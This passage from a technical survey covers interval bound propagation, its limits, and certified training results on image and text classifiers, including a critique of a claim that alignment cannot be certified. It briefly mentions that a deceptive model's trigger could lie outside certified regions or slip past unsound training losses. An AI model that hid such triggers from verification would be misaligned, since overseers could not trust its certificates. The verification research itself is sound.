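This calculation leaves out the ReLUs, and without them one could avoid the problem by multiplying the layers together in advance. A ReLU turns an interval from $-R$ to $R$ into one from 0 to $R$, which only halves the radius, so adding ReLUs reduces IBP's growth factor from about 51 to about 25 per layer. After ten layers the radius is still above $10^{14}$. The true range is far smaller, because a rotation preserves distances and a ReLU never increases them. No input in the region is further than $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from its centre, so no output can be further than 64 from the centre's output, however deep the network is.

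### A network with tight bounds always exists

IBP does badly on networks with random weights, but any continuous function can be approximated by a network on which IBP is accurate. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves this for any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region. For any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval, on every box of inputs in the region, has both ends within $\delta$ of the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on that box. A single point counts as a box, so the network also computes $f$ itself to within $\delta$.

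The proof cuts $f$ into horizontal slices, each at most $\delta/2$ high. For each slice, the network adds up local bumps, each of which equals 1 on one box of a grid and falls to 0 just outside it, and then caps the sum at 1 with the same device that made the $|x|$ network certifiable. Because of the cap, a slice contributes an error of at most $\delta/2$, however loose the bounds on its bumps are. On any box of inputs, only two slices can add error to each end of the interval, so the error at each end is at most $\delta$.

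The theorem also applies when $f$ is itself a trained network. If a complete verifier can show that $f$ is robust with some margin, another network exists that is just as accurate and that IBP can certify. Baader and colleagues conclude that when training fails to find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser failed.

They leave open how large the network has to be. The network in the proof is far too large to build, since a grid with only ten steps per pixel has $10^{784}$ cells for a 28 by 28 pixel image. Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions. For $m$ inputs, they also reduce the number of ReLUs per bump from $10m - 3$ to $4m + 2$, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially with $m$.

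A cleverer construction might need fewer neurons, but no efficient construction can work for every function unless P equals NP. If a program could quickly convert any network into a nearly equivalent one with tight interval bounds, running IBP on the new network would give the approximate maximum of the old one. That would be enough to solve the satisfiability problem quickly. So a developer who already has a robust network may still find it hard to construct a certifiable version.

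### Functions that no network can bound exactly

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape passes a simple test on the points −2, 0 and 2. The output must be positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2, and IBP must certify these signs on every interval of radius below 1 around each point. Intervals around neighbouring points can therefore come arbitrarily close to touching, at −1 and 1.

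A network with the right signs must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its output changes continuously. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, its IBP bounds on some interval strictly between them include that output. Here that output is 0, so the bounds include 0 on an interval where the certificate requires every output to be positive.

This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, as a concrete case shows. The function $1 - |x|$ has the right signs. If a network computes it as $1 - p - q$, with $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ as before, IBP gives a lower limit of $1 - 2r$ on the interval from $-r$ to $r$. It therefore certifies the middle point only for radii below ½. Steps that are capped at 1 do better. Let

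$$S(z) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{z+w}{2w}\right)\right), \qquad f(x) = S(x+1) - S(x-1) - \tfrac12.$$

The function $S$ rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from $-w$ to $w$, and IBP bounds it exactly because $z$ passes through it along a single path. When $x$ is within $1 - w$ of the middle point, the first step is at 1 and the second is at 0, so $f$ is ½. Within the same distance of either outer point, $f$ is −½. With $w = 0.01$, IBP certifies this four-ReLU network at all three points with a radius of 0.99. A radius of 0.999 needs steps ten times as steep, and no finite steepness covers every radius below 1. The existence theorem guarantees a network for each tolerance chosen in advance, while Mirman and colleagues require one network to succeed as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

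Mirman and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for the large gap in accuracy between certified and ordinary image classifiers. The explanation seems weak. Tests on images use a small, fixed radius, and the theorem does not apply if images of different classes are more than twice that radius apart. Mirman and colleagues also observe that their proof does not carry over to networks that use the absolute value as an activation function. If the obstacle in the theorem were the main cause of the gap, these networks should be easier to certify, but preliminary experiments suggested that they were no easier to train or certify.

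A second theorem in the same paper allows gaps between the regions but covers only networks with one hidden layer. The points are spaced two apart with alternating labels, and IBP must certify a radius $\alpha$ around each. This is impossible for $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, which is nine for a radius of ½, even though a network with one hidden layer that is robust on these points always exists. To make its output rise and fall repeatedly, such a network needs neurons with opposing slopes that are active together, and IBP adds their radii even where the slopes cancel. The steps in $S$ avoid this because a second layer caps each of them.

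Tighter methods have the same kind of limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which piecewise linear functions can be expressed by a network for which these methods give exact bounds on every box. The table lists the paper's results and earlier ones it reports for IBP.

| Method | One input, only rising or only falling | One input, convex, such as the absolute value | One input, any shape | Larger of two inputs |
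|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linear relaxation, one neuron at a time | Yes | Yes | Unresolved in the paper | No |
| Relaxation of all neurons in a layer jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not treated in the paper |

The last column is surprising, because the larger of two numbers is easy to bound by hand. It never decreases as $x$ or $y$ grows, so its maximum on a box is its value at the top corner. A network can compute it as $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the upper side of the triangle that encloses the ReLU gives

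$$y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) \;\le\; y + \frac{x - y + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x + y + 1}{2} \;\le\; \frac32,$$

although the true maximum is 1. No other finite ReLU network avoids the error completely. The proof zooms in on a point where $x = y$, until every neuron nearby either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. On such a small square, the network's bounds are no tighter than those of the single-ReLU formula, so on a square with side $s$ they overshoot by at least $s/2$. The existence theorem tolerates this as long as the overshoot stays below $\delta$.

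### The convex relaxation barrier

The single-neuron limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier, also matters in practice. Their theorem covers methods that enclose each nonlinear layer separately in a convex set, including the fast linear methods and their duals. No such method, however well optimised, can give a tighter bound than the best relaxation of this type gives. The theorem assumes a convex input region and a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron independently, or on separate groups of neurons.

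The fast methods don't reach this limit, so Salman and colleagues computed it to find out how much those methods could improve. They solved a separate linear program for each bound on each hidden neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They then compared the results with those of a gradient attack and an exact solver on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

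One of the digit classifiers tested had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and had been trained against gradient attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, a gradient attack caused errors on 15.9 per cent of the test images. The exact solver reached its one-hour time limit on some images, so it showed only that the true figure was between 16.3 and 34.4 per cent. The fast method could not rule out errors on 71.3 per cent of the images. The best possible relaxation reduced this to 61.6 per cent, still at least 27 percentage points above the true figure.

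In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues estimated the largest pixel change each network could withstand, using ten images from each dataset. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change that fooled the network in an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the largest change the relaxations could certify. Some of this gap may come from weak attacks. Untrained networks gave similar results.

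Other methods get past the barrier by treating more of the network jointly. In the example with the larger of two numbers, $x$ cannot exceed 1, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) \le 1 - y$. Adding $y$ gives the correct bound of 1. This inequality uses the individual limits on $x$ and $y$, whereas the triangle uses only the limits on their difference. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* tightens the relaxation of a single neuron by using the limits on each of its inputs. On networks from a standard collection, its fast algorithm verified more than the best method limited by the barrier.

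Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several neurons of a layer in one convex set, but they too can give loose bounds. For example, the network $t = p + q - |p - q|$ always outputs 0, yet linear relaxation allows 1 through the pseudo-input $p = q = ½$. Enclosing $p$ and $q$ together doesn't exclude this pair, because it lies halfway between two real patterns, $(p, q) = (1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the bound on $t$ stays at 1. Removing the error would require relaxing both layers together, and doing that for a whole network is as hard as exact verification.

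### A claim that alignment cannot be certified

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) draws the much broader conclusion that nobody can formally certify an AI system as aligned over an open-ended range of inputs. A verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it approves every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. Agarwal argues that two independent barriers prevent any verifier from having all three properties.

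The first barrier combines the NP-completeness of verification with Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models, which have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. They have finitely many possible inputs, so checking every input would settle the question in principle. NP-completeness still applies, but it concerns an unlimited family of networks. No single fast method can be right about all of them unless P equals NP, which leaves open how long it would take to verify any particular network.

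The second barrier is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. A fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system could behave like an aligned one on every input tested. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The classifier counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between the two, so testing other inputs cannot distinguish them.

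But $\theta$ is the classifier's only parameter, and a verifier that reads it has the answer immediately. The proof assumes that a verifier can only run the system and observe its outputs, although the paper's definition of a verifier doesn't include this restriction. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on tests. It doesn't limit IBP, which reads the weights and covers infinitely many inputs in one pass. The two barriers also aren't independent for verifiers that read the weights. If P equalled NP, such a verifier could check linear specifications of ReLU networks exactly and quickly, which the second theorem rules out.

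Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 on a square of inputs. IBP certified smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the area, but failed on those covering 64 per cent or more. For the full square, its lower bound on the output was only 0.0002. The looseness of IBP is a simpler explanation for these failures than Agarwal's, which is that they show the gap predicted by the second theorem. Each of the 32 neurons switches state along a line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact check would be quick. The network also reached only 95 per cent accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may break the specification somewhere on the square, in which case no sound method could certify the whole square.

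The paper does not rule out sound and fast certificates on a bounded region of inputs. Agarwal expects that ensuring the region covers the inputs a system will receive in deployment will be harder than computing the certificate.

### Networks trained to be easy to bound

A verifier that rejects many good networks is still useful if developers can train a good network that it accepts. Worst-case theorems don't show whether developers can do this. The hardness proofs use networks that encode logical formulas, and the depth calculation uses random weights. The impossibility theorems cover only certain functions, such as the maximum of two inputs. Every network that computes such a function has an imprecise bound on some region, but developers may not need to certify that region.

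Salman and colleagues also tested digit networks of the same size, trained with Kolter and Wong's method to have tight linear bounds. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, the exact solver finished within its time limit and found a true error rate of 14.5 per cent. The best relaxation gave an upper limit of 17.2 per cent, and the fast method 18.3 per cent. The barrier applies here too, but the best relaxation's limit is less than three percentage points above the true error rate. Salman and colleagues therefore say that the barrier need not be a problem for certified training, and they cite the success of IBP training.

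The depth calculation suggests that such training has to limit the growth of the IBP radius. The radius cannot grow if the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most 1. In the random network with 4,096 neurons per layer, meeting this condition by scaling alone would mean dividing every weight by about 51, which would also shrink any difference between two inputs 51-fold at every layer. Training could instead concentrate each neuron's weights on a few inputs, or keep most ReLUs switched off throughout the region so that their intervals have no width. Each of these restricts what the network can compute, and none of the theorems gives the resulting loss of accuracy on photographs or text. In the small digit network, error on unaltered images was 4.1 per cent after training for pixel changes of up to 0.1, close to the adversarially trained network's 3.3 per cent. It was 39 per cent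 after training for changes of up to 0.3.

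## Training experiments on image classifiers

Training a network to be easy to bound lowers its accuracy by an amount that researchers have had to measure, nearly always on small images. The attack set around a test image contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a radius $\varepsilon$. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an ordinary image file stores it in 255 steps, so a radius of 2/255 lets the adversary move each value by up to two steps. The usual test sets are the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs (32 by 32 pixels, ten classes), and two versions of the ImageNet photo collection at 64 by 64 pixels, one with all 1,000 classes and the other, TinyImageNet, with 200.

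### Interval training in 2018

Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network can learn to withstand the interval adversary. At each training step, IBP carries the attack set through the network and returns a lower and an upper limit for the score of every class. The method then assembles the worst list of scores that these limits allow, with the right class at its lower limit and every wrong class at its upper limit. With $z$ for the scores of the unaltered image, $\hat z(\varepsilon)$ for the worst list and $y$ for the right label, the training loss is

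$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y).$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which increases when the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The first term rewards accuracy on unaltered images, and the second is a sound upper bound on the loss that any attack can cause.

An untrained network has such wide intervals that the second term provides little useful training signal. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training. They then slowly enlarge the region and lower $\kappa$ to ½, and they found that the region had to grow gradually. Training on a larger region than the one used for testing also helped. Their best digit classifier for a test radius of 0.1 was trained with a radius of 0.2.

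After training, an exact solver spent up to ten minutes on each test image, and any image it could not settle, even with a linear relaxation, counted as an error. On digits with a radius of 0.3, the proven upper bound on the error rate fell from 19.3 per cent, the best earlier result, to 8.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell from 78.2 to 68.0 per cent, a certified accuracy of 32 per cent. But the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 50.5 per cent of unaltered photographs, compared with 16.7 per cent after ordinary training.

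The trained networks had also become easy to bound. For the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP alone gave an upper bound of 68.4 per cent on the error rate, close to the exact solver's 68.0. A gradient attack caused errors on 65.2 per cent of the images, so the true worst-case error rate was between 65.2 and 68.0 per cent. At the smaller radius of 2/255, the IBP bound was looser, at 55.9 per cent compared with the solver's 50.0.

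Interval training was also fast. One pass through the digits took 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a method based on linear relaxation. This speed made it feasible to train on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, using a network with 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden neurons. The network reached a certified accuracy of 6.1 per cent at a radius of 1/255, where a constant guess would get 0.1 per cent. It classified only 16 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 51 per cent after ordinary training. These results are now dated, but they made interval training the standard for later methods to improve on.

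### Why a looser bound trained better

In the same experiments, the linear relaxation method left a verified error of 79.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 11 points worse than IBP, even though its bounds are tighter. Some of this gap may be due to network size, since Gowal and colleagues trained networks of up to 17 million parameters with IBP but couldn't scale the other method beyond 1.2 million. But later comparisons on a shared architecture have also found that training with tighter relaxations often gives worse networks.

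According to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the training loss of the tighter methods, which is discontinuous and sensitive to small changes in the weights.

Fast linear methods can give a discontinuous bound even for a single neuron. As the lower bound on each ReLU's output $h$, they commonly use $h \ge z$ if the interval for its input $z$ extends further above zero than below it, and $h \ge 0$ otherwise. Suppose $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, and a wrong label's score is $-h$, which can never exceed 0. If $b$ is −0.01, the rule picks $h \ge 0$ and the upper bound on the score is 0, which is exact. If $b$ is 0.01, the neuron's input ranges from −0.99 to 1.01, so the rule picks $h \ge z$ and the bound becomes 0.99. Changing $b$ by 0.02 moves the bound by almost 1, and the gradient on either side does not reflect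 the jump. IBP gives a bound of 0 in both cases.

The sensitivity comes from the upper line, whose slope $u/(u-l)$ depends on all the earlier weights. An early weight therefore enters the final bound through ratios, which then multiply the ratios of later layers. If we hold every layer but one fixed, the IBP bound is a continuous, piecewise linear function of that layer's weights. Gradient descent relies on the gradient staying roughly the same over a small step, which is a safer assumption for IBP.

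The finding has exceptions. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation only for the final output, which gives tighter bounds than plain interval bound propagation (IBP). Mao and colleagues trained both methods on one architecture with the same tuning procedure. CROWN-IBP certified more images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.1 per cent against 56.0) and on TinyImageNet at 1/255 (22.1 against 19.8), but IBP certified more on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (35.3 against 32.6). Extra tightness can therefore help at small radii, as long as the loss stays easy to optimise. Balauca and others have tried to make the tighter losses easier to optimise by smoothing them with random noise, but in 2024 Mao and colleagues still rated intervals the most effective relaxation for training.

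### How training tightens the intervals

In earlier work, Mao and others measured how tight the intervals become, using a ratio called propagation tightness. For the network's local linear approximation, this is the radius of the tightest possible output interval divided by the radius that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP's interval is as tight as possible, and a value near 0 means that it is far too wide.

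Two linear layers show what a network must give up to reach 1. Suppose input $j$ has radius $r_j$ and reaches the output through several hidden neurons $k$, with weight $w_{kj}$ into each neuron and weight $v_k$ out of it. The input then adds

$$\Big|\sum_k v_k w_{kj}\Big|\, r_j \;\text{ to the exact radius, and }\; \sum_k |v_k w_{kj}|\, r_j \;\text{ to the IBP radius.}$$

The two are equal only if every path from that input to the output has the same sign. The $|x|$ network doesn't meet this condition, because its path through $p$ is positive and its path through $q$ is negative.

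The rule handicaps an image classifier. Suppose one feature responds when a certain pixel is bright and another responds when the same pixel is dark. Under the rule, they cannot both count in favour of the same label, although useful features of a photograph often overlap in this way. Training can get around the rule by switching neurons off, but this leaves the network with fewer features.

The number of inactive neurons does not explain the lost accuracy, however. Which neurons a method can keep active seems to matter more than how many. On digits with a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that two newer methods switched off more neurons than IBP but still had higher standard and certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.3, the same methods kept more neurons active than IBP did.

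Mao and colleagues also sampled 50 random perturbations to estimate how many neurons change state somewhere in the attack set. Networks trained with interval training at a radius of 0.1 had about a third as many of these neurons as networks trained with a strong form of adversarial training. A complete verifier has fewer cases to split when fewer neurons change state, so certified training also makes a network easier to verify with methods other than IBP.

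The most informative comparison is between tightness and certified accuracy. At small radii, networks with higher certified accuracy have looser intervals, and those with the highest have a tightness close to 0. A complete verifier run after training provides their certificates. At larger radii, every method produces much tighter intervals, and tightness is no longer clearly linked to certified accuracy.

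### Between an attack and a bound

The training loss doesn't have to be a sound bound if a stronger verifier produces the proof after training. Since about 2023, the leading methods have trained networks against an adversary more restricted than IBP's.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, runs a gradient attack on the real image. It then draws a small box around the input the attack finds, moves the box if necessary to keep it inside the attack set, and computes interval bounds for that box alone. On the $|x|$ network with $x$ between −1 and 1, the attack finds $x = 1$. A box of radius 0.2 then covers the inputs from 0.6 to 1, where $q$ is zero, and IBP returns the true maximum of 1 instead of 2.

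SABR's result depends on the attack finding the right region. In the 64-input neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(s \cdot x - 63)$, let each input take any value from −1 to 1. As before, the gradient attack never leaves its starting point. A box of radius 0.2 can raise $s \cdot x$ by at most 12.8, far too little to activate the neuron, so SABR computes a maximum of 0 when the true maximum is 1. Its loss is therefore unsound, and it can miss a rare trigger that a full interval bound would catch.

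TAPS, from the group behind *CTBENCH*, divides the network instead of the input region. IBP bounds the activations at a middle layer, which gives a box of possible values. A latent attack then uses gradient search through the later layers to look for the worst point in that box. Finding the true worst point would give a sound bound, but the search may miss it. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the search underestimates it, and the method relies on these errors partly cancelling. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

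The simplest intermediate method, MTL-IBP, averages two losses, one from an attack and one from IBP:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the differences between class scores before computing the loss. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) calls such losses expressive if they rise continuously from the attack's lower bound to IBP's upper bound as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. SABR's loss is also expressive, with the size of its box serving as $\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss.

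| Method | Adversary during training | Is the training loss a sound bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Searches real inputs | No, it is a lower limit |
| SABR | Searches real inputs, then gets full interval freedom in a small box | No |
| TAPS | Gets interval freedom up to a middle layer, then searches | No |
| MTL-IBP, CC-IBP | Weighted mixture of a search and a full interval bound | No |
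| IBP | Full interval freedom over the whole region | Yes |

An unsound loss doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a separate program produces it. Mao and colleagues use MN-BaB, and other groups use OVAL or α,β-CROWN. All three programs split the problem into cases and certify an image only if every case passes.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the mixtures improved both standard and certified accuracy. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, IBP classified 67.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly and certified 56.0 per cent, while MTL-IBP reached 78.8 and 64.4 per cent. Interval training had evidently restricted the networks more than the final proof required. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 48.5 to 54.3 per cent, but certified accuracy rose only from 35.3 to 35.4 per cent.

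Adversarial training with a single gradient step per image takes little compute but sometimes fails suddenly. The network still resists one-step attacks, but its accuracy against attacks with several steps falls to almost zero. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, prevented this failure by adding an IBP component to the loss. With shallower networks and longer training, networks trained with IBP alone resisted attacks at large radii on CIFAR-10 better than networks trained against a ten-step attack. A network can learn to resist only the particular attack used in training, and training with a bound over the whole region makes that harder.

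### Accuracy in 2026

The newest methods add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has had only adversarial training. The teacher is accurate and resists attacks well, but a verifier can prove little about it. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains a student with CC-IBP and also pulls the student's activations before the last layer towards the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, in which the student sees the attacked image and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered one. A separate IBP term keeps the student easy to verify.

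The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both as percentages. The figures for ordinary training, IBP, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP come from Mao and colleagues, those for adversarial training and CC-Dist from De Palma, and those for AD-CERT and SortNet from Melis and colleagues.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 / not tested | 91.3 / not tested | 48.0 / not tested |
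| Adversarial (first 500 images for certificates) | 88.2 / 1.2 | 78.2 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 17.4 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
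| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

All rows except SortNet use CNN7, a small convolutional network with seven layers, as many as the 17-million-parameter network of 2018. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels with all 1,000 classes, CC-Dist reached a standard accuracy of 28.6 per cent and a certified accuracy of 14.1 per cent at 1/255. Its teacher had a standard accuracy of 40.3 per cent. Gowal and colleagues noted in 2018 that much larger networks without robustness training had already reached 83.9 per cent on ImageNet.

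The row for adversarial training shows that these networks can have certified accuracy well above zero, contrary to a common impression. Mao and colleagues list it as roughly zero, but they tested only ten images per network before giving up. De Palma tested 500 images and certified 17.4 per cent of them for the TinyImageNet teacher, against 32.6 per cent for the student. Even 500 images may be too few for a reliable estimate, since on the larger ImageNet set the student's certified accuracy was 5.6 per cent for the first 500 images and about 14 per cent overall.

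On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's student had almost 20 points less standard accuracy than its teacher, but its accuracy under a strong suite of attacks was only 5.3 points lower, at 36.7 per cent compared with 42.0. The verifier certified 35.8 per cent, so the remaining relaxation gap was less than one image in a hundred. Nearly all of the loss is therefore on images that the student misclassifies without any attack.

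On easy tasks, interval training loses almost no accuracy. For digits at a radius of 0.1, AD-CERT certified 98.5 per cent of the test images and classified 99.3 per cent correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for ordinary training. Interval training therefore does not always reduce accuracy as much as it does on photographs. The large losses on photographs may reflect the difficulty of the task, the limited size of the network, or both.

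SortNet's results suggest that architecture matters too. Its layers are built so that no output can change by more than the largest change in any pixel, which gives a simple bound. It certifies 40.4 per cent of images at 8/255, well ahead of every ReLU network in the table, but falls behind at the smaller radii. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius.

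### How much of the progress comes from tuning

AD-CERT beats the best earlier ReLU results on photographs by an average of 0.37 percentage points of certified accuracy, a small margin in this field. For comparison, De Palma reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of half a point on either side of the mean over six repetitions of CC-Dist at 8/255.

Tuning can have larger effects. When Mao and colleagues corrected errors in earlier code and searched systematically for good settings, plain IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 52.9 to 56.0 per cent. On digits with a radius of 0.3, the best newer method's reduction in certified error compared with IBP shrank from 8 to 2.5 per cent.

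Every certified training method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one configuration of each can favour whichever method got the better setting. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched 300 configurations per method and dataset, and kept those for which neither accuracy could rise without the other falling. Nearly all earlier published results were worse in both accuracies than some configuration they found. On TinyImageNet, retuning alone improved MTL-IBP by about two points in both accuracies. This is more than AD-CERT's lead, which might disappear if both methods were tuned equally.

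In the retuned results for the larger radius, 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared, including plain IBP, appeared among the best trade-offs, and the differences were modest. They conclude that progress at this radius has stalled, which is consistent with the figures since 2018. Certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen by less than four points at 8/255, from 32.0 to 35.8 per cent, compared with 15 points at 2/255. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. For digits at a radius of 0.3, six methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, there should have been no such images.

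Even the published levels are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and some settings do well on those images by luck. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, every resulting trade-off curve was worse than the one from tuning on the test images.

### What the mixtures cost

An IBP certificate takes little compute, and training improves the same bound that later serves as the proof. Methods that mix attacks and bounds lose this advantage and leave part of the work to a complete verifier. In the study by Kaulen and colleagues, verifying the selected SABR networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and led to the same ranking, so most of the extra time went to cases that the verifier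 could not settle anyway. But the networks are small, and the experiments don't show that a complete verifier could do the same for a network a thousand times larger.

There is also a limit to how far training can lean on the search. Melis and colleagues varied the weight $\alpha$ of the IBP term on TinyImageNet from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Standard accuracy rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy rose too at first, but then it dropped sharply. Some pressure from the interval adversary is necessary, though a very small weight is enough. (The weight understates the influence of the IBP term, because a loose bound makes that term much larger than the other.)

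### Small images and tiny perturbations

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a single certificate at 2/255 covers up to $5^{3072}$, or about $10^{2147}$, distinct images. No search could check a noticeable share of them. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of that size, so the certificates for all 10,000 test photographs together cover a vanishing fraction. Most of the rest are noise, but they also include every photograph that the network will be given in use.

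A developer can run the verifier on a new photograph to prove that small changes won't alter the network's label, but this doesn't prove that the label is right. Certified accuracy on test images only estimates how often the network will be both right and stable on similar photographs. The guarantee covers the worst case within the small region around each photograph but only the average case across regions, and it doesn't extend to unfamiliar kinds of input. A deceptive model's trigger would most likely lie far outside these small regions.

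Robustness inside the region carries over to some larger changes but not others. Mao and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption that the certificates do not cover. Networks with certified training did much better than ordinarily trained ones on some of these, but both the certified and the adversarially trained networks failed on images with altered brightness.

These experiments may be harder than the safety problem in one respect. A classifier passes only if it scores the right label above every other label, so an ordinary mistake counts as a failure. Christiano's standard of acceptable behaviour would allow that mistake and forbid only a narrow class of outputs. A network might keep more of its ability while meeting such a standard, but we can't learn how much more from experiments that count every wrong label as a failure.

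## Attempts to certify transformers and language models

Words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by a small amount such as 2/255, so to certify a text classifier, researchers first had to decide which texts count as close to a given one and then find intervals that contain them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) did both for small networks in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

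Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are much harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. They multiply uncertain numbers together, which a plain ReLU network never does, and a model that writes text also takes its own output as input. Some advocates of formal proof have therefore proposed leaving the model unverified and requiring proofs about the programs it writes.

### Replacing words with similar words

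Jia and colleagues let the adversary replace every word of a text with a similar one. In one of their two tasks, a network decides whether a film review from the IMDB dataset is positive or negative. In the other, it decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the adversary may change only the second sentence.

Each word has at most eight substitutes. These are its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In this set, words with opposite meanings are far apart. At test time, a language model also rules out substitutes that would make the text much less likely. The median review still has $10^{31}$ variants, and the review with the most has $10^{271}$.

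IBP needs limits for each number that enters the network. At each position in the text, Jia and colleagues therefore take the vectors of all allowed words and draw the smallest box that contains them:

$$l_j = \min_{w \in S} \varphi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S} \varphi(w)_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed words and $\varphi(w)_j$ is the $j$th number in the vector of word $w$. One box per position replaces the $10^{31}$ variants. But the boxes also contain pseudo-inputs. If two words have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), their box is a whole square, including the corner (1, 1), which belongs to no word.

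A layer that outputs the sum and the difference of the two numbers would turn these vectors into (1, −1) and (1, 1). Their box is then the line between them, so it has no spurious corners. Jia and colleagues learned such a layer during training and drew the boxes after it. When they left the layer out, or drew the boxes before it, a convolutional network reached at most 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

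With the layer in place, interval training worked well. The table shows the convolutional network's percentage accuracy on 1,000 test reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and recombines them.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, with four random variants of each review added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
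| Interval training | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The worst-case accuracy of the interval-trained network is between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent, so the relaxation gap is at most 0.8 points. Computing the certificates took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. On unaltered reviews, the network's accuracy was 81 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after ordinary training. On the sentence pairs, the best network had a certified accuracy of 72.7 per cent.

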